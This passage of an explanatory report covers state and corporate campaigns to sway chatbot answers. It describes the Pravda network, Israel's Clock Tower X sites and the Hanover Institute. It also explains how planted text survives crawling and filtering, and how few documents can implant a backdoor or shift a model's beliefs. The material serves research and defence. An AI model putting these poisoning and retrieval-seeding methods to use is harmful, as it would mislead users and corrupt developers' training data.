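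Whether the food additive causes cancer would be a poor target for its maker, since regulators, charities and journals have all written about that general question. Only a handful of pages, all of them the company's, might cover whether one particular rat study used contaminated feed. A sponsor can also create a void by inventing a term or an objection that nobody else has had reason to write about.

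Sites that imitate local newspapers benefit from the same scarcity. An earlier NewsGuard audit, in 2024, found that ten leading chatbots repeated stories planted by Dougan 32 percent of the time, citing his fake local news sites as if they were reliable. American partisan groups run many such sites. In June 2024 NewsGuard counted 1,265 partisan or fake local news sites aimed at Americans, slightly more than the number of daily newspapers left in the country. Most of their owners wanted to reach voters through search engines and social media, before chatbots mattered much. But a chatbot that looks up a small town's politics may now find few other sources.

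All of this is evidence about retrieval. The most direct evidence about weights comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The group found Pravda text in public crawls and then tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. When given the opening sentence of a known article, the model could sometimes continue it almost word for word, so some of that text is in the weights. However, the model may have learned the text from other outlets, because the Pravda sites copy from them. The test also does not show that the model would repeat the article's claims to someone who asked an ordinary question.

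### Clock Tower X

The intent is much clearer in Israel's case, because the contracts are public. In August 2025 Israel engaged Clock Tower X through the advertising group Havas Media. Clock Tower X is run by Brad Parscale, who managed part of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. US law requires firms that do political work for foreign governments to file their agreements with the Department of Justice, where journalists found this one.

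The first contract was worth $6 million, and most of it was not about AI. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's foreign policy magazine, reported that at least 80 percent of the content was meant for young people on TikTok, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets. The firm also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT, so this seems to mean getting chatbots to frame subjects the way the client wants. The contract also tied the firm's performance to "sentiment movement" among the people it reached.

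By May 2026 Clock Tower X had received over $15 million. In June the firm filed a new schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October (Clock Tower X (2026)). These payments and the earlier $15 million add up to the $46.5 million that news outlets now report.

That sum paid for more than attempts to influence chatbots. The new schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising", but The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) traced much of the first $15 million. About $6 million went to SparkFire, a company whose AI holds text-message conversations with Americans, and just under $5 million went to a political strategist's firm for advertising, polling and consulting. More than $500,000 bought advertisements through a subsidiary of Salem Media, a Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. The breakdown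 does not list the cost of the websites separately, and it could be a small part of the total.

Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* counted at least 11 of the websites, each with its own name and subject. Econora covers economic cooperation, Justorium covers law, Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker, and Truth About Iran criticises Iran. Most attract a few hundred visitors a month. The firm has to file its material with the U.S. Department of Justice, which lists 38 filings of "informational materials" between 29 May and 2 August 2026, or more than one every two days.

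Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the contractors used an imitation AI platform to design the pages. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built the platform and tested which pages it picked up. Pages did best when they cited solid sources, kept a factual tone and had a tight structure. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim was to make the client's information more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question.

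Early tests found no effect. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites, but the team declined to publish any data.

Later tests went better for the client. In July 2026 the investigative outlet Drop Site News published *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza*. It reported that Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, said "Yes" when the outlet asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity's top source was Allyvia, one of the Clock Tower X sites. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. Democracy Now!'s *Drop Site News* (2026) used the one-word answer as a headline.

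These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The failures were with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the clearest successes were with Perplexity and Copilot. The sites also had several more months to add pages and rise in search rankings. The question to Perplexity was also very close to Allyvia's whole subject, how Americans benefit from the alliance with Israel.

The chatbot might have answered "Yes" without the site, because the question asks for a judgement and many American sources would give the same answer. A citation shows that the page was available to the chatbot, and perhaps that it helped. To find out whether the site caused the answer, a tester would have to ask the question repeatedly with the Clock Tower X pages in the search results and then with those pages removed.

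The word "train" in the Drop Site headline has caused the same confusion as the Pravda reports did. In August, Responsible Statecraft summarised the investigation as showing that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on data from the sites. Citations cannot show that a model was trained on the sites, because they come from search. Finding the pages in a public crawl would show only that a developer could have trained on them. The sites have been online since about October 2025, long enough for some newer models to have learned from them. To show that any did, researchers would need answers collected with search switched off.

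Parscale told the Washington Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything", since his filings disclose the work and every site carries a notice naming Israel as the client. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims made by Iran. He argued that making sure search and AI systems contain accurate information was "ethical and critical". His argument depends on whether the information is accurate, and some of it is fiercely disputed. Drop Site describes one article that casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl, in 2024.

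### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a second contractor for the Israeli government, the New York advertising firm Piro, tried something closer to the front-group campaigns of the tobacco and oil industries. Piro runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the government's advertising agency, again through Havas. The institute has the name, layout and footnotes of a Washington think tank, but Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, citing The Guardian, says it has no legal existence or physical address.

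The Guardian counted 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, published in nine days. That is nearly 14 reports a day, averaging about 4,500 words each. Software almost certainly wrote most of it. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* put three articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which classified everything but the bibliographies as machine-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a different detector flagged 11 of 12 articles with high confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but a team of human researchers could hardly have kept up that pace.

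It is unclear how much the reports cost, though the usual figure is $900,000. The Jerusalem Post (2026) found two work orders in the filings. The larger, for $900,000, was for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and included $400,000 for video production and $100,000 for measuring results. The smaller, for $100,000, was for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative", which matches the reports much better, and Politico, which first reported the story, linked the articles to that sum. The filings do not show that either order paid for Hanover alone. If the smaller order covered the reports, the text from the first nine days cost at most 18 cents a word. The Sugar Research Foundation paid the equivalent of about $50,000 for one review in the 1960s, but that review had Harvard authors and appeared in a leading journal, unlike Hanover's reports.

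Each headline is a question somebody might type into a chatbot, such as "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" or "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" The site includes llms.txt, a plain-text file meant to help language models read a website. The reports are neutral in tone and sometimes contradict the client. One rejects a theory promoted by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents on campus.

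The report on starvation uses a technique similar to the tobacco companies'. It concedes that several organisations have concluded that Israel restricts Gaza's food supply, then argues that their agreement adds little because they all assembled and judged the evidence in a similar way. It calls six documents from five bodies "a count of assertions". A sponsor could make the same argument against any scientific consensus, since researchers who reach the same conclusion have usually used similar methods. The argument sometimes has merit, because studies that share a flaw can all be wrong. But the report would have to identify the flaw, and in the passage 404 Media quotes, it only observes that the methods are alike.

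Hanover only partly fits the definition of a front group, because it discloses its sponsor at the foot of each page. The Jerusalem Post reports that the site expressly declines to call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". The firm's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that its purpose was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Someone who reads only a chatbot's summary may never see the disclosure.

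Within days, ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited Hanover in Politico's neutral tests, according to a passage quoted in *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*, an opinion piece by Malouf, a public relations consultant. When the Jerusalem Post asked whether the IDF was the most moral army, almost the exact title of a Hanover report, Perplexity relied heavily on the institute. Claude and Gemini did not cite it. The site was far too new to be in any model's training data, so these results reflect only retrieval. They also show how quickly a page can influence answers to a question by repeating its wording.

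| Operation | Sponsor | Money on record | Output | Stated aim | Results so far | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Unclear; a company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it | None | About 3.6 million articles in 2024 | None published | Cited in 8 to 12 percent of answers in two audits | Retrieval, plus one test of weights |
| Clock Tower X | Israel | $46.5 million reported, for all its work | At least 11 sites | "GPT framing results" | No citations in two early tests; later cited by Perplexity and Copilot | Retrieval |
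| Hanover Institute | Israel | $100,000 to $1 million | 124 reports in nine days | To "educate the U.S. public" | Cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, but not by Claude or Gemini | Retrieval |

Writing pages to answer specific questions seems to have mattered more than volume. The Pravda network published about 30,000 times as many articles in a year as Hanover did in its first nine days, yet chatbots cited it mainly on obscure questions. Chatbots cited the Israeli sites, which had a few hundred pages, on questions of general interest because the contractors wrote each page to answer a particular question. The comparison is rough, since different people tested different chatbots more than a year apart, but it suggests that a sponsor with a modest budget should spend it on choosing questions.

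### A trade anyone can hire

Marketers call this kind of work generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older trade of raising a page's rank in search results. In a 2023 paper, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term and tested nine ways of rewriting a page so that an AI search engine would use more of it. Adding quotations, statistics and citations increased a page's visibility in the answers by up to about 40 percent. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, did little good. Market Brew's tests for Clock Tower X led to much the same advice.

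Most customers want to sell something. Piro advertises "AI Story Optimization" to brands, and says it maps the Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts, product reviews and forums that models read, then scores each by how much it shapes their answers. Politicians have followed. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes campaigns competing to have chatbots recommend their candidate when people ask who is best on an issue. Thakker (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in September on another Israeli-funded website that seemed built for chatbots.

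There is nothing wrong with writing a clear, well-sourced page for chatbots to find. A cancer charity could hire the same consultants to make its advice on smoking easier to retrieve, and perhaps should. The technique becomes a problem when the sources are selected to mislead or when readers can't tell who paid for the page. It works equally well for honest and misleading pages, because it changes how a page presents its evidence, not how good the evidence is.

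Even if contractors are paid only to influence search results, their pages could also end up in later models' training data without anyone intending it. An explanatory style and an answer to a specific question help a page get retrieved, and the Olmo 3 quality classifier scores similar features highly. None of the tests of Clock Tower X or Hanover described above can show whether this has happened.

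### Has any industry done this to science?

The closest known case is an AI tool for criticising epidemiology papers. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Louis Anthony "Tony" Cox Jr, a Denver risk analyst, was developing it to find places where research mistakes correlation for causation. Cox advised the first Trump administration on air pollution and has done work for Philip Morris USA and the American Petroleum Institute. In emails to industry researchers, he described the project as a way to weed "propaganda" out of epidemiology.

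The newspaper also reported that Cox had let the petroleum institute copy-edit some of his findings. Cox replied that the institute had suggested only one small change, and pointed out that he has also received public research money.

Reviewers should ask whether a correlation is causal. The worry is about applying that question automatically and only to cast doubt. Few single studies of pollution can prove a cause, because researchers can't ethically expose people to dirty air for 20 years. Instead, they reach a conclusion by combining population studies with animal experiments and knowledge of the biology. A program that marked down each study separately could produce thousands of individually reasonable criticisms and leave the impression that the whole field is unfounded. Tobacco companies spent decades making the same complaint about research linking smoking to lung cancer.

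But these criticisms would reach a model only if somebody published them where a crawler or search engine could find them. The Guardian's account is about how Cox wants people to assess research, and is not evidence that anyone is seeding models through retrieval or training.

Tobacco-control groups have warned that cigarette companies could try to influence what chatbots tell people about smoking and vaping. The concern is reasonable given the companies' record, but it is largely an inference from that record, without a contract or internal document showing a company doing it.

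As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a company or trade association seeding training data with doubt about a scientific finding. But such a campaign could exist without being publicly known. The Israeli operations came to light because a law on foreign agents requires contractors to file their agreements, invoices and articles with the US government. An American chemical company that hired the same contractors to write about its own product would not have to file anything under that law. Discovery can also take longer than the four years that AI assistants have been in wide use. The ghostwriting of the 2000 glyphosate review stayed hidden for 17 years.

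## How planted text gets into a training corpus

A sponsor who wants to change a model's weights, and not just its search results, first has to get text into a training corpus. Most web pages never make it into one. The chance that a piece of planted text reaches the final corpus is its inclusion probability. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HALFLIFE, a method for estimating this probability, and applied it to comments that outsiders post on web pages.

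### Comments on other people's pages

HALFLIFE divides the journey into three stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first term is the chance that an outsider can place text on a page. The second is the chance that the text is still there after a crawler saves the page and software extracts the readable part. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The second and third terms apply only to pages that got through the previous stage.

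The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. To measure how often planted comments survive text extraction, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced real comments with planted ones, and ran a text extractor that the Olmo 3 team also used. The planted comments were questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9 percent of them remained in the extracted text.

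The third term combines three filters. Simple rules about blocked addresses, length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages. An English filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of the pages that passed both. Overall, 5.5 percent of the pages passed all three filters. Deduplication made no further difference.

The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. To get 250 planted comments into the corpus, an attacker would have to try on roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor.

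Most of those attempts would fail immediately, because only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages (3.4 percent) would have comments, and some of those pages let only registered users post. In a separate sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only such pages, and posts there succeeded at the same rate afterwards, the attacker would have to try more than 800,000 pages. That is still within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated posting.

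The researchers also point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in the Olmo 3 team's data. This comparison overstates the attack, since someone would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share. Comments are also short, and the 250 that survive would contain about 9,400 words in total, roughly as many as two of the Hanover Institute's reports.

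The wording of a comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not significantly improve. This is probably because the filters judge whole documents, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. A crude comment can get into a corpus on a good page, and a campaign would gain little by polishing it.

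The estimate leaves out some obstacles. The researchers posted comments only to test sites on their own machines, to avoid harming real ones, so no moderator or spam filter could delete them. They sampled pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so the figure doesn't account for the chance that a crawler never visits a page, or doesn't return after the comment appears. They also tested only one open pipeline, and the leading companies' filters may behave quite differently.

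Buying advertisements would not get around these obstacles. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. A crawler that ran the pages' scripts would do little better. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, about three-quarters of the slots displayed something, but it sat inside a sealed frame from another site, which keeps the advertisement out of the page's own text. The few slots that contained text held only Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

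The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers approve and print in the style of their own journalism. A crawler can save them as easily as any other article, and they would suit a doubt campaign much better than a banner ad.

### How much depends on the filters

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked text from tools that opponents of AI had put online to waste crawlers' time or feed them errors. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools. It stored nothing from five other sites, for reasons such as that they blocked AI crawlers or loaded their text with scripts.

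The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, for pages from one of the three sites, Nepenthes, which generates an endless series of linked pages of nonsense. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 of its pages, and one of those was in FineWeb. This is close to the result from their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which had let through 3 percent of the site's archived pages. A single page is weak evidence, but it gives some support to simulations such as HALFLIFE.

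They also ran several kinds of text through reconstructions of three public pipelines: FineWeb, the older C4, and the stricter DCLM. One kind came from Poison Fountain, a service that produces fluent technical writing and news with deliberate mistakes.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
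| Nepenthes nonsense, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The same planted text could therefore be hundreds of times more likely to enter one developer's corpus than another's, even if both start from the same crawl. This makes it hard to apply the 0.13 percent figure generally. Poison Fountain's text got through two pipelines more often than ordinary pages did, partly because it was all in English, while only 28.1 percent of the crawl sample was. No pipeline removed it for its mistakes. Most of the removals came from a rule about how many words contain letters, which removed genuine documentation even more often.

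### Propaganda in Common Crawl

DFRLab's April 2026 audit looked for known propaganda in Common Crawl's archive. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's operators make crawling easy by publishing a full list of its pages, and DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the site as more valuable.

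The increase is striking, but the total is small. The whole Pravda network was publishing roughly that many articles every four days, and its English-language site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them. The audit can't support DFRLab's prediction that these pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russia, because the pages would still have to pass a developer's filters and then measurably affect the model.

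DFRLab used older propaganda in its completion test of Llama 3.1 405B because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its pages. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl archived that article at least 17 times during 2023.

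Another Russian site, RRN, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive by the end of that year. It belonged to Doppelgänger, an operation separate from the Pravda network. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of RRN's text.

DFRLab also checked Glassbridge, a network of propaganda websites run by Chinese public relations firms. Common Crawl had indexed many of the sites, but the archived pages that DFRLab opened contained no articles, because the text appears only after a browser runs the page's scripts.

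### What a completed article proves

DFRLab's method relies on models' ability to memorise and recite text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a standard test for memorisation, in which researchers give a model the first 25 tokens of a training document and check whether it produces the next 25 exactly. Models can do this for many documents, especially software licences and other boilerplate.

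A match does not prove that the model was trained on that exact passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could complete some passages word for word even after the researchers had removed them from the training data. Some of these passages are easy to guess, such as a numbered list of American presidents with their years in office, which a model could continue if it had learned the dates from anywhere. A long news article is much harder to guess, so Llama almost certainly learned from the RT article or from close copies of it.

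A failed test is harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered out the RRN pages, or it may have trained on them without the model memorising any of them. DFRLab correctly concludes that archived pages are not guaranteed to be used in training, but the test can't show that Meta left these pages out.

A doubt campaign that rewords its argument forty times to get past deduplication gives the model no single passage to memorise. It could in principle shift the model's answers without a completion test detecting it.

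Searching the corpus itself gives a firmer answer about inclusion, but only for developers who publish their training data.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Earlier attacks went through a few known sources instead of the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two of these attacks.

The first attack exploited the way large collections of captioned images are distributed. The maintainers publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains on the list have expired, so a stranger can buy them and supply different images under the old captions. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two well-known collections. They bought a few domains themselves, served no images from them, and counted more than 800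 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

One proposed fix is for maintainers to publish a digital fingerprint of each original image, so that software can reject any image that has changed. Maintainers of six collections adopted it. However, the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals.

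The second attack targeted Wikipedia. Developers usually train on its official snapshots, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. Someone who added false text to an article just before it was copied could get that text into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removed it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would work for 6.5 percent of English-language articles and a median of 8.2 percent across the languages they studied. They did not test the estimate by editing Wikipedia, and they acknowledged that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below those rates.

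To counter this, they proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. They reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it.

A doubt campaign has little use for either trick. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so buying a domain later does not change what the archive already holds. And a campaign whose claims look respectable can leave them in public view. Carlini and colleagues concede that protecting Common Crawl is harder, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and nobody reviews changes. They raise the idea of trusting only material that appears on many different websites. That would stop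 a lone attacker, but a campaign that controls forty sites could meet that requirement.

### A sponsor's own sites

The food additive's manufacturer doesn't need anyone's permission to publish on websites that it or its front groups control, so HALFLIFE's first factor becomes 1. The campaign also controls the whole document, so it can write a page that the filters are likely to keep. Whether a crawler will visit remains uncertain, and crawl coverage can change greatly in a year, as the Pravda site's jump from 37 pages to 40,000 shows.

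An established publisher with large websites gets into a training corpus easily, whatever its purpose. The best measurements of this route come from state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed state-owned and state-influenced news outlets and extracted all their pages from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, which yielded 118 million articles. The English-language corpus alone contained 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times as many as the Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl.

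State media makes up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. Its share is much higher in languages with less text online, such as Uyghur (17.8 percent) and Belarusian (7.8 percent). A sponsor disputing a health finding in a small country could likewise supply a noticeable share of a model's training text in the local language.

How many times an article appears in a corpus depends on how the developer removes duplicates. FineWeb's developers remove them within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus again each time Common Crawl saves it. Li and colleagues found that removing duplicates across the whole corpus would have cut the 118 million articles to 58 million, an average of about two copies of each. The Olmo 3 team's deduplication would normally leave one copy.

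The other text in a corpus also matters, and some of the best of it is disappearing from new crawls. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of the English state-media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after 2024 mainly to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. If the researchers apply older ratings to the outlets, the share still rises, but from 33 to 82 percent.

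*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap among news sites in general. The study examined robots.txt files, in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 percent of reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. In September 2023 only 23 percent of the reputable sites had disallowed any AI crawler.

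Reputable publishers have reasons to block crawlers, including wanting to be paid for their work. But a sponsor wants crawlers to visit, so its share of the available text rises as other publishers block them. It is unclear how far this applies to health questions, because the study covered news sites, and a medical charity or public health agency may want its advice in training data as much as the manufacturer does.

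None of these studies measured front groups, but the method Li and colleagues used would work for them. A researcher could extract and count the FineWeb pages from the think tanks named in the tobacco, oil and pesticide files.

### Press releases and syndicated articles

A company can pay a distribution service to send its press release to many websites at once. Crawlers then have many chances to collect the release, although deduplication may remove exact copies.

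DFRLab found that a press release can reach a model's weights. Glassbridge's sites also carry paid press releases, which, unlike the network's articles, appear in the pages Common Crawl saves. One came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. Llama reproduced it almost word for word and recalled phone numbers and web addresses from other companies' announcements. These examples don't show how often models memorize press releases.

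Chinese state media is a larger example, because the government sends scripted articles to many newspapers to print. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the companion page to *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), searched the public corpus CulturaX for documents that shared many five-word sequences with such articles or with a Communist Party study app. It found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenary meetings, the rate reached 24 percent.

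The overall rate and the rate for one subject differ so much because sponsors syndicate text mostly on the subjects they care about. A doubt campaign would probably show the same pattern. Its press releases might be a negligible part of a corpus but a large part of the text about one additive. An audit that reported only the overall share would not show this.

The comparison is limited because a government can order newspapers to print an article, while a company can only pay or persuade them, and because the matching method counts documents that copied only part of an article. For a company, though, partial copies of a press release may be more useful than full ones. If a journalist rewrites the manufacturer's announcement, deduplication is likely to keep the new document, which carries the newspaper's name instead of the company's.

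### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the one website that a sponsor can safely assume developers will use. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 model, and 1.5 percent of the Pile, a 2020 corpus. It accounts for 0.067 percent of the documents in the Olmo 3 team's data. That figure is not strictly comparable because it counts documents rather than words, but Wikipedia's share has clearly shrunk as corpora have grown. Its influence is probably greater than its share suggests, because other websites copy and paraphrase it.

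Companies have long paid people to edit Wikipedia. In 2013 volunteers blocked more than 250 accounts that they linked to Wiki-PR, a firm that wrote and managed articles for clients. In 2015 they blocked another 381 in a case known as Orangemoody, where undisclosed editors had charged businesses to create and protect articles. Since 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has required paid editors to disclose their employer and client. Editors who comply usually suggest changes on an article's discussion page and let others decide. This is a legitimate way for a company to correct a mistake.

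Undisclosed editing is harder to measure because it is meant to look like ordinary editing. The timing attack that Carlini and colleagues described needs luck because volunteers quickly remove obvious vandalism. But a sentence saying that "some researchers dispute" a finding, with a real journal article as its source, might stay for years and appear in every snapshot taken during that time. The known cases mostly involved businesses and individuals who wanted flattering articles about themselves. They are evidence that hidden paid editing happens on a large scale, but not that it has shifted articles about science.

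A doubt campaign may not need to pay a Wikipedia editor. Wikipedia's guidelines for medical topics favour review articles over single studies, for good reasons, so an honest volunteer will look for reviews and may cite one with a hidden sponsor, such as the ghostwritten review on glyphosate. Disclosure rules for editors cannot reveal that sponsor, because the undisclosed interest is in the source rather than the editing.

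### Journal papers

A campaign that works through academic papers may have the most dependable route into a training corpus, because developers such as the Olmo 3 team seek those papers out. The Pile drew about 14 percent of its text from PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers. That was nearly ten times the share it drew from Wikipedia.

A free paper is easier to collect than one behind a paywall, and many journals will make a paper free if the authors or their funders pay a fee. The fee is typically a few thousand dollars, less than Monsanto expected to pay one co-author in 2012. Paywalls don't keep papers out of a training corpus completely. Abstracts are usually free, and some publishers now sell AI companies access to their content. Informa, which owns the publisher of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, announced such an agreement with Microsoft in 2024.

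The Pile's figure covers biomedical papers in general, so it does not show how many industry-funded papers a corpus contains or how often the papers that cite them repeat their claims. Researchers could check this by searching open corpora for papers whose hidden authorship is already documented, such as those in the Monsanto files, and for passages that repeat their conclusions.

They could also check which version of a paper a corpus contains. If a developer collected a PDF of the 2000 glyphosate review before the retraction, that copy would still look like a sound review by three independent scientists.

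## How much planted text it takes to shift a model

If several of the additive manufacturer's articles get into a corpus, whether they change the finished model depends on the amount of planted text. Researchers can measure the effect reliably only by training models on known amounts of it. Training is expensive, so they use small models. The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, while the Llama model that DFRLab tested has 405 billion.

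### 250 documents and a trigger

The best-known result is about backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then hundreds of random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the corpus contained 250 of these documents, but not when it contained 100.

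The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In another test, a backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success also depended on how many planted examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

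There is a simple reason why clean text gives so little protection here. Training pushes a model towards whatever usually follows a given context in the corpus. Suppose that, of all the text that answers some question, D tokens express doubt and A tokens state the finding plainly. A model that reproduced the corpus faithfully would express doubt with probability

D / (D + A)

A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so A is zero and the result is 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. For the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer, A is enormous and grows as developers collect more text. Real models do not follow this formula exactly. They generalise from related text, and the failure with 100 documents suggests that they need a minimum number of examples to learn anything. But the formula shows why a result about triggers may not carry over to a topic that thousands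 of accurate pages already cover.

Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow subset, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Nolan (2025), writing for Fortune, also kept the condition that a specific phrase or pattern has to trigger the bad behaviour. Other reports described the finding more broadly. PC Gamer mentioned the backdoor but treated the study as a finding about how much data someone must control to influence a model's behaviour in general, and CoinGeek ran a headline about poisoning "any AI model". Specialists have also read too much into the study. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues, along with Zhang and colleagues, with showing that planted behaviour survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues wrote that they had not tested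 this.

The figure of 250 documents can also be too low when the planted text is short. Graf and colleagues used it to work out how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on. But Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a planted comment of 37.5 words has only about 50. If the amount of text matters, and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the text in 250 of Souly's documents.

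### Preferences without a trigger

A doubt campaign depends on belief manipulation, which far fewer experiments have tested. Zhang and colleagues trained five models, with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, or 100 million tokens, split among 50 product comparisons and 50 false factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison therefore received about a million tokens. Each had only 40 training chats, so the same chats must have appeared hundreds of times.

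After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers about both products and facts more often than clean models did. The paper is often cited for a much lower poison rate, 0.001 percent, which the researchers tested only with the gibberish backdoor.

The researchers thought an attacker could reach 0.1 percent of the training data through well-timed edits to Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 percent of the corpus they sampled from. Wikipedia's share has since shrunk so much that the same attack would reach only about 0.004 percent of the documents in the Olmo 3 team's data.

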